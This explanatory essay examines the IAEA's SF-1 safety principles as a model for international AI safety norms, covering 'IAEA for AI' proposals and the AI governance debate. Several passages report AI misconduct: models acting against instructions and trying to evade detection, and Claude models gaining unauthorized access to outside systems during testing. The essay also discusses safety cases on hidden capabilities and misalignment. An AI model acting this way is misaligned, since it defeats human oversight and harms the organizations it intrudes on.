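# The IAEA Fundamental Safety Principles (SF-1) as a template for AI safety norms

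## What is SF-1, and what force does it have?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and works to keep it safe and out of weapons. Its basic statement on safety is the 21-page *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), numbered SF-1. SF-1 sets one objective and ten principles for everything that exposes people to radiation risks, from power reactors to hospital X-rays. People who want international rules for advanced AI often name the IAEA as a model, but most of them are thinking of its weapons inspections, which SF-1 does not cover.

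### One agency, three kinds of work

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich traces the IAEA, founded in 1957, to US President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal. She writes that Eisenhower wanted both to share civilian nuclear technology and to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Both aims still shape the agency, whose protective work falls into three fields. Safety covers accidents and everyday exposure to radiation. Security covers theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts. Safeguards are the accounting and inspection by which the agency tries to detect a state diverting nuclear material to weapons.

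Safety and safeguards are easy to confuse because both can bring foreign experts to the same reactor. A safeguards inspector checks whether all the uranium and plutonium is where the operator's records place it, while a safety reviewer checks things like whether the cooling pumps would survive a flood. A plant can satisfy the inspector and still be dangerous. Japan's nuclear material, for example, was under full IAEA safeguards when three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down in 2011.

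The legal basis also differs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards through binding agreements, and the IAEA's governing board can report violations to the UN Security Council. Nothing comparable exists for safety. The IAEA cannot close a plant or send safety inspectors into a country that does not want them.

SF-1 is a safety document and covers only facilities and activities for peaceful purposes. It addresses security only where a measure also serves safety, such as a locked door that prevents both theft of a radioactive source and accidental exposure to its radiation.

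### How three texts became one

The IAEA issued its first safety standard in 1958. According to *International Safety Standards*, a set of IAEA training slides, the agency worked from the bottom up for decades: its staff collected experience from practice and derived requirements from it. Statements of general principle came later. The agency's Board of Governors approved three, on nuclear installations in June 1993, radioactive waste in March 1995 and radiation protection in June 1995.

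The three texts were technically compatible but worded differently. The preface to SF-1 calls the old division between nuclear safety and radiation protection "hardly justifiable at the conceptual level". In 1995 the Board asked the agency's secretariat to consider merging the three texts. Drafting meetings began in 2000, and the Board approved the result in September 2006. The drafters moved some of the older principles into more detailed documents and wrote the remaining ten for senior officials with no training in nuclear science.

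Eight other bodies sponsor SF-1 jointly with the IAEA:

- the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom)
- the Food and Agriculture Organization
- the International Labour Organization
- the International Maritime Organization
- the Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD
- the Pan American Health Organization
- the UN Environment Programme
- the World Health Organization

SF-1's ten principles condense a long record of practice, which matters to anyone hoping to copy them. The Board approved SF-1 eleven years after its request, and by then the agency had been writing detailed standards for 48 years. The drafters could assume that regulators, licences and dose limits already existed.

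### The objective and the ten principles

SF-1's objective is "to protect people and the environment from harmful effects of ionizing radiation". Paragraph 2.1 adds that this protection must come "without unduly limiting" the facilities and activities that create the risk. SF-1 therefore aims for the highest standard of safety that can reasonably be achieved, which is lower than the highest standard achievable. It does not call for eliminating reactors or X-ray machines, although that would reduce radiation accidents.

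The same paragraph names three kinds of measure. The first controls people's exposure to radiation and the release of radioactive material. The second limits the likelihood of events that might lead to a loss of control over a reactor core, a chain reaction or a radiation source. The third mitigates the consequences of such events if they happen. "Safety" here means only safety from radiation, so it doesn't cover accidents such as a worker falling off a ladder in a reactor hall.

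The ten principles, in plain words, are these:

1. Responsibility for safety: whoever runs a facility or activity answers first for its safety.
2. Role of government: the state maintains a legal framework and an independent regulator.
3. Leadership and management: organizations must lead and manage for safety, starting at the top.
4. Justification: a facility or activity must do more good than harm overall.
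5. Optimization: protection must be as high as it reasonably can be.
6. Limitation: no individual may bear an unacceptable risk.
7. Present and future generations: protection extends to distant people, later generations and the environment.
8. Prevention of accidents: all practical efforts must go into preventing accidents and limiting their damage.
9. Emergency preparedness: plans for an emergency must exist before it happens.
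10. Existing or unregulated risks: action against risks outside regulatory control, such as radon in houses, must be worth its costs.

Paragraph 2.3 requires a state that adopts SF-1 to apply every relevant principle on this list, though some will matter more than others in a given case.

### Fundamentals, requirements and guides

The IAEA leaves dose limits and design rules out of SF-1 and puts them in two lower tiers of documents, the Safety Requirements and the Safety Guides. The agency's *Safety Standards and Security Guidelines* explains that Requirements use "shall" to state what people must do to ensure protection, while Guides use "should" to recommend ways of doing it. Users may choose an equivalent alternative to what a Guide recommends. The Board of Governors approves the Requirements, and the Director General approves the Guides.

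Safety assessment shows how the lower tiers develop a principle. SF-1 covers it in two paragraphs under Principle 3, which call for a systematic analysis of normal operation, how failures might occur and their consequences. Nobody may build and commission a facility until the regulatory body is satisfied that the proposed safety measures are adequate.

One tier down, a whole Requirements document, GSR Part 4, covers the subject. It calls for quantitative analysis, independent verification of the assessment and a "graded approach", which means effort in proportion to the hazard. For nuclear power plants, several Guides add enough detail for an engineer to work with. The IAEA's *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities* (2025), another set of training slides, lists them by number. SSG-2 covers deterministic analysis, in which engineers assume a particular failure, such as a broken coolant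 pipe, and calculate whether the plant stays within its limits. SSG-3 and SSG-4 cover probabilistic analysis, in which engineers estimate how often chains of failures would damage the core or release radioactive material.

National regulators help shape the text at every stage. The secretariat drafts it, expert committees review it, member states comment on it, and the Commission on Safety Standards, whose members are senior officials of national regulators, endorses the result. The regulators' involvement partly explains why states adopt the rules voluntarily.

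### The science underneath

Much of the basis for the standards comes from two expert bodies. The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) compiles and assesses evidence on radiation exposure levels and their health effects. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a non-governmental body of specialists, issues recommendations on protection. Neither body can make law, but the IAEA considers their work when it writes standards, and states then decide what to enact.

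The path can be slow. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last overhauled its radiation rules in 1991, it adopted the ICRP's 1977 advice with some exceptions, according to the NRC's July 2026 proposal for new rules.

A footnote in SF-1 states the assumption on which a good deal else depends, that no threshold exists below which a dose of radiation carries no risk. Regulators usually go further and use the linear no-threshold model, in which the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose:

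added risk = k × dose

The ICRP puts k for fatal cancer at roughly 5 percent per sievert, the unit of dose weighted for its effect on the body. A dose of one millisievert, a common annual limit for members of the public, would then add a fatal cancer risk of about 1 in 20,000.

That figure also shows why the assumption is so hard to test. If 20,000 people each received one millisievert, the model would predict one extra cancer death among the thousands of them who will die of cancer anyway, and no study could detect it. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, likewise reports that researchers struggle to distinguish cancers caused by radiation from all the others at doses below a few hundred millirem (a few millisieverts). SF-1 acknowledges that its approach to low doses relies on assumptions made under uncertainty. The assumption still has a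 large practical effect, because if every dose carries some risk, a legal limit does not separate safe doses from unsafe ones, and there is a reason to reduce exposure even below the limit.

### Who has to obey

According to the preface to SF-1, the principles bind the IAEA in its own operations and bind states in operations that the IAEA assists. Everyone else may adopt them "at their own discretion". Even the word "shall" in the Requirements does not bind any state by itself; the Requirements use it so that a government can copy the wording into its own regulations.

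The Spanish regulator, CSN (2026), reports that most states use the IAEA's safety standards as a benchmark when they write or amend their rules. In *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes checking its own assessment principles against the standards and says that countries use them in different ways. In any country, SF-1 gets its force from that country's law and regulator.

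The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), a treaty twelve years older than SF-1, makes many of the same ideas binding on its parties. They must run a licensing system, separate the regulator from anyone who promotes nuclear energy, place prime responsibility on the licence holder and keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. The treaty covers only civil nuclear power plants on land, a much narrower scope than SF-1's. Its preamble describes a commitment to "fundamental safety principles" rather than "detailed safety standards", and calls the treaty an "incentive" convention. Each party reports on its own compliance, and the others read the report and ask questions at a meeting held at least every three years. The debates are confidential. The only procedure for resolving disagreements about what the treaty means is consultation between the parties.

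The tenth of these meetings took place in April 2026, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) gives a fair picture of how well the incentive works. The parties sent one another 5,481 written questions and answered all but 79. Of the 98 parties, 87 attended, 13 filed no report, and 11, including China, filed late. The *Summary Report* acknowledges that incomplete participation weakens the process, but none of the 13 parties that filed no report runs a nuclear power plant, which limits the damage.

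One party reported a worse gap, telling the meeting that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a plant in an armed conflict. The plant was Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026) condemns Russia's seizure of the plant. Russia is also a party to the convention and took part in the same meeting.

The IAEA's peer reviews also work by invitation. In November 2026, experts from eight countries, including China, France and the United States, finished a 16-day review of one South Korean reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (2026). Another mission that month examined Jordan's regulatory framework, found it "well-established" and suggested improvements in line with the agency's standards, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reviews Jordan's nuclear regulatory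 framework* (2026). Such visits give a regulator outside criticism and some support at home when it asks for money or powers, but the host decides what to do with the advice.

The United States is now testing how much force this system has. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and the rule that exposure must be as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), which is the core of Principle 5. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would remove ALARA from its regulations but keep the dose limits. It would also keep the linear no-threshold model, even though ALARA rests on it, as the American Institute of Physics points out. The US Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026).

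SF-1 does not legally prevent any of this. The convention might, because the United States is a party and Article 15 explicitly requires ALARA at nuclear power plants. The NRC could reply that its substitute, a set of measures that grow stricter as doses approach the limit, is equivalent. Other parties can press the issue at the next review meeting, but they can do little else under the treaty.

### Has anyone revised it?

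SF-1 has not changed since the Board approved it in 2006, and no draft of a successor had appeared by late 2026. In May 2025, the Commission on Safety Standards approved a long-term plan in which the IAEA (2025) expects the Safety Fundamentals "to remain stable" but wants to review them against newer lessons in nuclear and radiation safety. The Swiss regulator ENSI, whose director chairs the commission, puts this a little more strongly in *Long-term strategy for IAEA safety standards adopted*. It lists "review and, if necessary, revision" of the Fundamentals among the plan's points and says that all 26 member countries agreed.

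Progress since then has been procedural. According to the Russian regulator, Rostechnadzor (2025), the commission agreed in December 2025 to review the more than 130 standards every five years. In September 2026 the European Union told the IAEA's Board that it was still looking forward to the plan's implementation. The rewriting now under way is one tier below SF-1, where the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile* (2026) proposes a full revision of the design requirements for nuclear power plants. The long-term plan gives a reason to change the top tier slowly, since states may have copied the Fundamentals and Requirements into their own regulations, which no longer match the standards after each change.

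## What would an "IAEA for AI" borrow, and what are the objections?

Most plans for an "IAEA for AI" start from the agency's inspections. Many also include safety standards, often as a secondary task, and some don't clearly separate the two. The distinction matters because several common objections to such an agency apply to inspections but barely apply to safety standards.

### Five proposals

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, sketched an International Artificial Intelligence Agency based on the bargain that made the IAEA possible. States without nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear technology, and in return they promised not to build bombs and accepted inspections. Chesterman's agency would share the benefits of AI and enforce a few "red lines". The main one would ban weapons that act without meaningful human control and any AI that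 might become uncontrollable. Another would require states to prevent the use of AI systems that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer.

Safety standards are "an additional function" in the plan. Chesterman notes that they were a side task in the early IAEA too, and that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 exposed serious gaps. The plan does take one element from nuclear safety, a requirement that states notify the agency of AI emergencies that threaten other countries. A treaty concluded after Chernobyl requires similar notification of nuclear accidents.

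OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, is the best-known version and borrows from both the safeguards and safety sides of the IAEA. They expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" eventually for every project above a threshold of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment, which is far more power than the IAEA has over reactor safety. Projects below the threshold would face no licences or audits. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then implement it.

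The most detailed plan is that of Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The agency would set standards, monitor compliance and spread access to the technology, and it would grow in five steps:

1. National AI safety institutes test the newest models.
2. The institutes share data and agree on methods.
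3. Governments develop common standards at AI summits.
4. Monitoring begins, at first by simply checking whether companies have published what they promised.
5. Auditors visit data centres.

A separate treaty would supply the pressure, since only countries with a certified system of regulation could import the most advanced chips.

Belfield also borrows both kinds of IAEA work but calls them both "safeguards". Belfield's plan compares agreed methods of testing AI with "IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety", which do not exist. The IAEA's safety reviews are voluntary, whereas Belfield's agency would attach monitoring and trade penalties to safety rules. The IAEA has never had that combination, so we cannot tell from its record whether states would accept it.

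Brundage, an AI policy researcher, defended the idea in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* in June 2025, while Iran was being bombed. Brundage wants an agency with access and credibility. Access means knowing where the largest data centres are and being able to check that no chips have gone missing and that nobody has smuggled out a model's weights (its trained parameters). Credibility would come from an expert, international staff that sticks to establishing facts. The agency would also audit AI systems at the largest data centres against minimum safety and security standards, combining safeguards with safety work.

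Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, draws on safeguards alone and takes no position on whether an agency should exist. About once a year the IAEA judges whether each state is keeping its safeguards obligations, by comparing what the state declares with what inspectors find and with outside information such as news reports. Krawec looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools used in these evaluations and discusses three in detail:

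| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources, refreshed twice a day | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High: researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary reports by states beyond their legal duties | Extra disclosures by developers, such as incidents and results of adversarial tests | Medium: depends on the companies' goodwill |
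| Itemized list of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low: needs a central authority that can demand it |

Of the three tools, the one most like counting uranium is therefore the least feasible. The most feasible one doesn't require an agency.

### Where SF-1 is missing

None of these five proposals works through SF-1's ten principles, and the wider literature also seems to have made little use of them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and never mentions SF-1. Hatz's search paired terms such as "IAEA" with "artificial intelligence", so it would probably have found an English-language text that adapted SF-1 to AI. Anyone who wants to use SF-1 as a template therefore has to do most of the comparison from scratch.

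Hatz sorts the works into four groups: the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The proposals for an "IAEA for AI" belong to the third group. The fourth is closest to SF-1's subject, since it covers how national regulators make nuclear plants and aircraft safe. Hatz describes the fourth group as relatively new and "quite optimistic", while most studies of the IAEA model focus on the model's limits.

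Hatz's main argument is that an analogy can be useful even when it fails as a blueprint. It can supply concepts, as when strategists adapt nuclear deterrence theory to rival AI projects. It can also help people anticipate problems. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected a US plan for international control of atomic energy as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which suggests that an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead would meet the same response. And it can make bold ideas respectable, because governments once seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. But an analogy can do all of this without showing regulators which nuclear rules would work for AI, which depends on how the two technologies differ.

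### Can anyone count software?

The most common objection is that AI inspectors would have nothing to measure. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can detect in tiny traces. AI is software, which anyone can copy. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between civil and military use, because a power plant does not need bomb-grade uranium. AI has no such line, since a system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

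Defenders of the agency reply that it could count chips and data centres. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a frontier training run could use tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. There are also few suppliers. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under export control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Brundage likewise points to TSMC, which dominates the production of the most advanced chips, and ASML, which builds the machines that TSMC depends on.

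AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disputes the comparison. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, predicts that Chinese manufacturers will eventually catch up, and notes that better algorithms reduce the need for chips. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if developers found ways to train frontier models with far less computing power or across many small sites.

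The reply works reasonably well for the few largest training runs, but not for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or change them. Once such a model is released, counting chips at the site where it was trained no longer helps, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can strip out its guardrails easily and cheaply.

This objection applies much less to safety standards. An evaluator who tests an AI model for dangerous behaviour mainly needs access to the model, although a register of chips would still help to find developers who avoid the test.

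### Do states agree on the danger?

Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed the danger of nuclear weapons before the IAEA existed. But Afina and Lewis wrote in June 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI, and worried that speculation about one would distract from harms already under way. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) also describes a continuing debate about whether, when and how catastrophic threats would appear.

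Belfield answers that tests of AI models can supply the evidence. Evaluators can measure, for instance, how much a model helps someone who wants to build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. This is a good answer for capabilities, but it does not convert test results into a quantity of risk, and AI has no unit of risk comparable to the sievert.

New evidence has also emerged since 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September 2026 that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported the same day that the United States and China remained divided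 over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to the market. Even if both governments accepted the same test results, they could still disagree about who should act on them.

### What happens when inspectors find something?

Wasil's main worry is enforcement. When whistleblowers revealed a secret Iranian nuclear programme, the IAEA inspected, found a violation and reported Iran to the Security Council. Sanctions and negotiations led to a deal that took effect in 2016. Under the deal, Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections, but the United States withdrew two years later.

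Wasil also cites Syria and Russia, but both cases concern the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is separate from the IAEA but has a similar design. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, and Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but no official OPCW investigation followed.

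These are failures of the states that had to act on the findings. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, as Brundage observes, but Iran was bombed anyway. Even Afina and Lewis, who reject the nuclear model for AI, call the agency "extraordinarily successful" in its safeguards work, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. An AI agency could probably establish facts, but it would still depend on powerful states to act on them.

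Brundage expects even the facts to be harder to establish sometimes. An agency might track the ten largest data centres but not the thousand largest, and it might not notice that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

Brundage credits the IAEA with helping to prevent another accident on the scale of Chernobyl. Fukushima complicates that claim, because it received the same top rating on the international accident scale, although it released much less radioactive material. The credit also belongs largely to operators and national regulators, since the IAEA can only advise them on safety.

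### Private companies and slow treaties

Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, but companies lead in AI, so an agency whose members are states might seem to have the wrong members. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two.

International law can address this by placing duties on states. Chesterman explains that states must already take due care that activities on their territory do not harm other states, and Klyman and Piliero themselves recommend following the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. Similarly, private utilities own many American reactors, and SF-1 expects the state to regulate them. Private ownership is therefore manageable if the state is willing to regulate. That willingness is uncertain in the United States, the country that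 matters most for AI, where The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes regulators as unlikely to intervene. In September 2026, a group of American technology executives agreed with President Trump to follow a voluntary code of conduct.

The objection about speed is harder to answer. The IAEA was founded four years after Eisenhower's speech, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970. Belfield accepts that an AI agency may take "years or decades" but argues that it can start small, as the IAEA did when its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Chesterman would leave much of the detail to industry standards, which can change faster than laws.

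Neither answer deals with Brundage's worry that a dangerous change to an AI system might take hours, minutes or even seconds. Nuclear inspectors think in "breakout times", the time a country would need to build a bomb once it decided to. The Iran deal aimed for a breakout time of about a year, which leaves time to negotiate. Brundage suggests that trustworthy AI auditors could watch for dangerous changes but says that nobody knows how well this would work. The speed of change is a problem for safety standards too, though less so for general principles than for detailed rules, which go out of date faster.

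### Other agencies to copy

Afina and Lewis would prefer a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses scientific evidence for governments. Chesterman considered such a body too weak. Canada and France announced plans for one in 2018, which became the Global Partnership on AI, and Chesterman thought the effort reflected a desire to exclude China. The UN has since created its own scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs. The panel can do for AI roughly what UNSCEAR does for radiation, but another body still has to write the standards.

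The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a closer match for that task. Belfield describes a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation on this model, which would certify countries' regulation and leave those countries to supervise companies. AI Frontiers also favours the ICAO as a guide, along with the International Telecommunication Union and the US Food and Drug Administration, because these bodies manage technologies and products already in wide use.

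Belfield sees an important difference between the ICAO and the IAEA in that the ICAO isn't backed by a non-proliferation treaty. But SF-1 isn't backed by one either, and most states still use the IAEA's safety standards as a benchmark. The ICAO and the safety side of the IAEA are similar models for an organization that only sets safety standards. Many of the scholars in Hatz's review would combine functions from several bodies rather than choose one as a model.

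### Where governments stand

Altman told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This resembles what a prospective reactor builder must do under SF-1. He also called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for fast reporting of incidents. Xinhua's account of his requests does not mention a new inspectorate, which the 2023 proposal he co-wrote had included.

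Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for two things that resemble the IAEA's work: common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and verification systems that let states check one another's commitments. He suggested beginning with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Clément Delangue, the head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, put more emphasis on openness. After a cyberattack on his company in July that involved an autonomous AI agent, he proposed requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do.

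The United States has ruled out the more ambitious designs for now. Trump said the country "rejects" global control of AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). An agency with compulsory inspections would achieve little without the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. Advisory standards could more easily work without American support, because companies and other states could still adopt them.

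UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had backed an agency like the IAEA in 2023, called for something closer to such standards at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. He urged states to develop, within a year, a "principles-based multilateral framework" with independent oversight. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common testing approaches, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that lack the means to apply these. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

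A day later he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He was drawing a comparison with nuclear safety, without mentioning bombs or inspectors.

Guterres's timetable looks optimistic. The Express Tribune calls international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and when he spoke in Bridgetown, the UN had not yet chosen the successor who would have to pursue the plan.

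## Who answers for safety under SF-1, and who would for AI?

Five of SF-1's ten principles are mostly about people and institutions: who is responsible for safety, who supervises them, how they manage it, what they do in an emergency, and who deals with hazards outside anyone's control. Applying these principles to AI mainly requires inferring from SF-1's wording, because the published comparisons are looser. *Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) draws on nuclear safety, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has likened outside evaluators to bank supervisors.

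### Principle 1: whoever runs it answers for it

Under Principle 1, the licensee has the prime responsibility for safety and cannot delegate it. Designers, manufacturers and contractors also have duties, but these don't reduce the licensee's. If a valve fails, the plant's operator cannot simply blame the manufacturer, because the operator had to verify the equipment's quality. A footnote adds that operating without a licence does not free anyone from responsibility. The duty therefore comes from creating the risk, and the licence only identifies who has it.

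AI has at least four candidates for the licensee's role. On SF-1's wording, the parties would compare roughly like this:

| Party | What it controls | Nearest role in SF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing and built-in safeguards | Designer, and also licensee while it runs the model |
| Cloud host | Hardware and access to it | Contractor |
| Deployer | The product, and the data and tools the model can reach | Licensee for its own activity |
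| User | Individual requests | None |

A reactor's designer does not normally run the plant, but a developer that offers its model over the internet also runs it, and can monitor use, change the safeguards and switch the model off. Principle 1 would therefore put the prime responsibility on that developer. A bank that builds a chatbot on the model would answer for its own choices, such as which accounts the chatbot can access. Users have no counterpart in the nuclear case, but SF-1 counts malicious acts among the incidents that safety measures must address, so a developer could not simply blame a user who asked for help with an attack.

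The European Union's AI Act (2024) divides the duties differently, separating the "provider" of an AI system from the "deployer" who uses it professionally. It has no separate category for cloud hosts. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider then keeps little more than a duty to cooperate. This could leave a gap if the original model has a fault that the new provider cannot find.

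Incidents at Anthropic show why the rule against delegation matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. An outside partner had built the test environments and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. The advocate Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), says the company told Congress that the misconfiguration best explained the incidents and later backed away from that explanation. Anthropic's account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) fits Principle 1 much better. It attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models' behaviour, one of them a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

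The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access. Under SF-1's logic, the institute would be the licensee because it was running the test, and Anthropic would be the designer.

### Principle 2: an independent regulator

Principle 2 requires the state to maintain a legal framework and a regulatory body with enough authority, competence, money and staff. The body must inform the public and consult interested parties. It must also be independent of the licensee and of anyone else who might put undue pressure on it. Japan's nuclear regulator lacked this independence before the Fukushima accident because it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan replaced it with a more independent authority in 2012.

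The EU AI Act comes fairly close to this principle. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the Commission could enforce the duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

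Two gaps remain. Developers don't need the AI Office's approval before they release a model, and the office is part of the European Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry. The second gap is a milder version of the conflict of interest that Japan's nuclear regulator had.

The United States comes closer to prior approval but has much less of a regulator. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to let the government review the cybersecurity risks of their most capable models. According to the think tank CFR, the government's access is voluntary and would begin up to 30 days before a company gives the model to other trusted partners. The order explicitly states that it does not create mandatory licensing, but an article in Just Security argues that it lays the foundation for a mandatory system by creating a government benchmark for dangerous cyber capabilities.

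The government's next steps looked less voluntary. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them until July. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Conner concludes that these steps amount to licensing. The Center is a critic of the administration, but this description seems fair, since both companies changed who could use their models because the government wanted them to.

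SF-1 expects licensing, but most of the other elements of Principle 2 are missing. Congress has not passed a law setting up the system, and the officials who run it answer to the president. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticizes the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

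Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking skills might help attackers or let developers train for it. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping such tests classified while publishing the criteria for when a model needs a review. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and asks Congress to add disclosure rules and court review. Both proposals would bring the system closer to SF-1.

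### Principle 3: leadership, and proof before the start

Principle 3 requires leaders "at the highest levels" to build safety into how they manage the organization, so that other demands do not compromise it. They must also promote a "safety culture", a term that spread after the Chernobyl disaster. In SF-1, this culture includes commitment and accountability at all levels and a questioning attitude that guards against complacency.

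An AI company's culture is hard to judge from outside, but decisions that require sacrifice offer some evidence. Amodei's examples for Anthropic include strict safeguards against biological misuse and a delay to Mythos. Calvin's list of criticisms includes Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that risks were under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A licensee has no such flexibility under SF-1, because paragraph 3.15 lets nothing start until the regulator is satisfied.

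In Britain and some other countries, operators of nuclear plants satisfy the regulator with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a main claim, such as "this reactor can operate safely for ten more years", into smaller claims that an inspector can check. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues want a similar burden of proof for AI. Under "affirmative safety", a developer of high-risk AI would have to show that it keeps certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The evidence could come from the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and from the company's practices, including its safety culture and readiness for emergencies.

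*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several kinds of argument that could support a safety case, including that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, and that it would not cause one even if it could. The first is the easiest to test, but it no longer holds once models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a safety case. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) bases its argument on eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low". Its previous report rated it "very low", according to a blog post on the new one, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*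 (2026).

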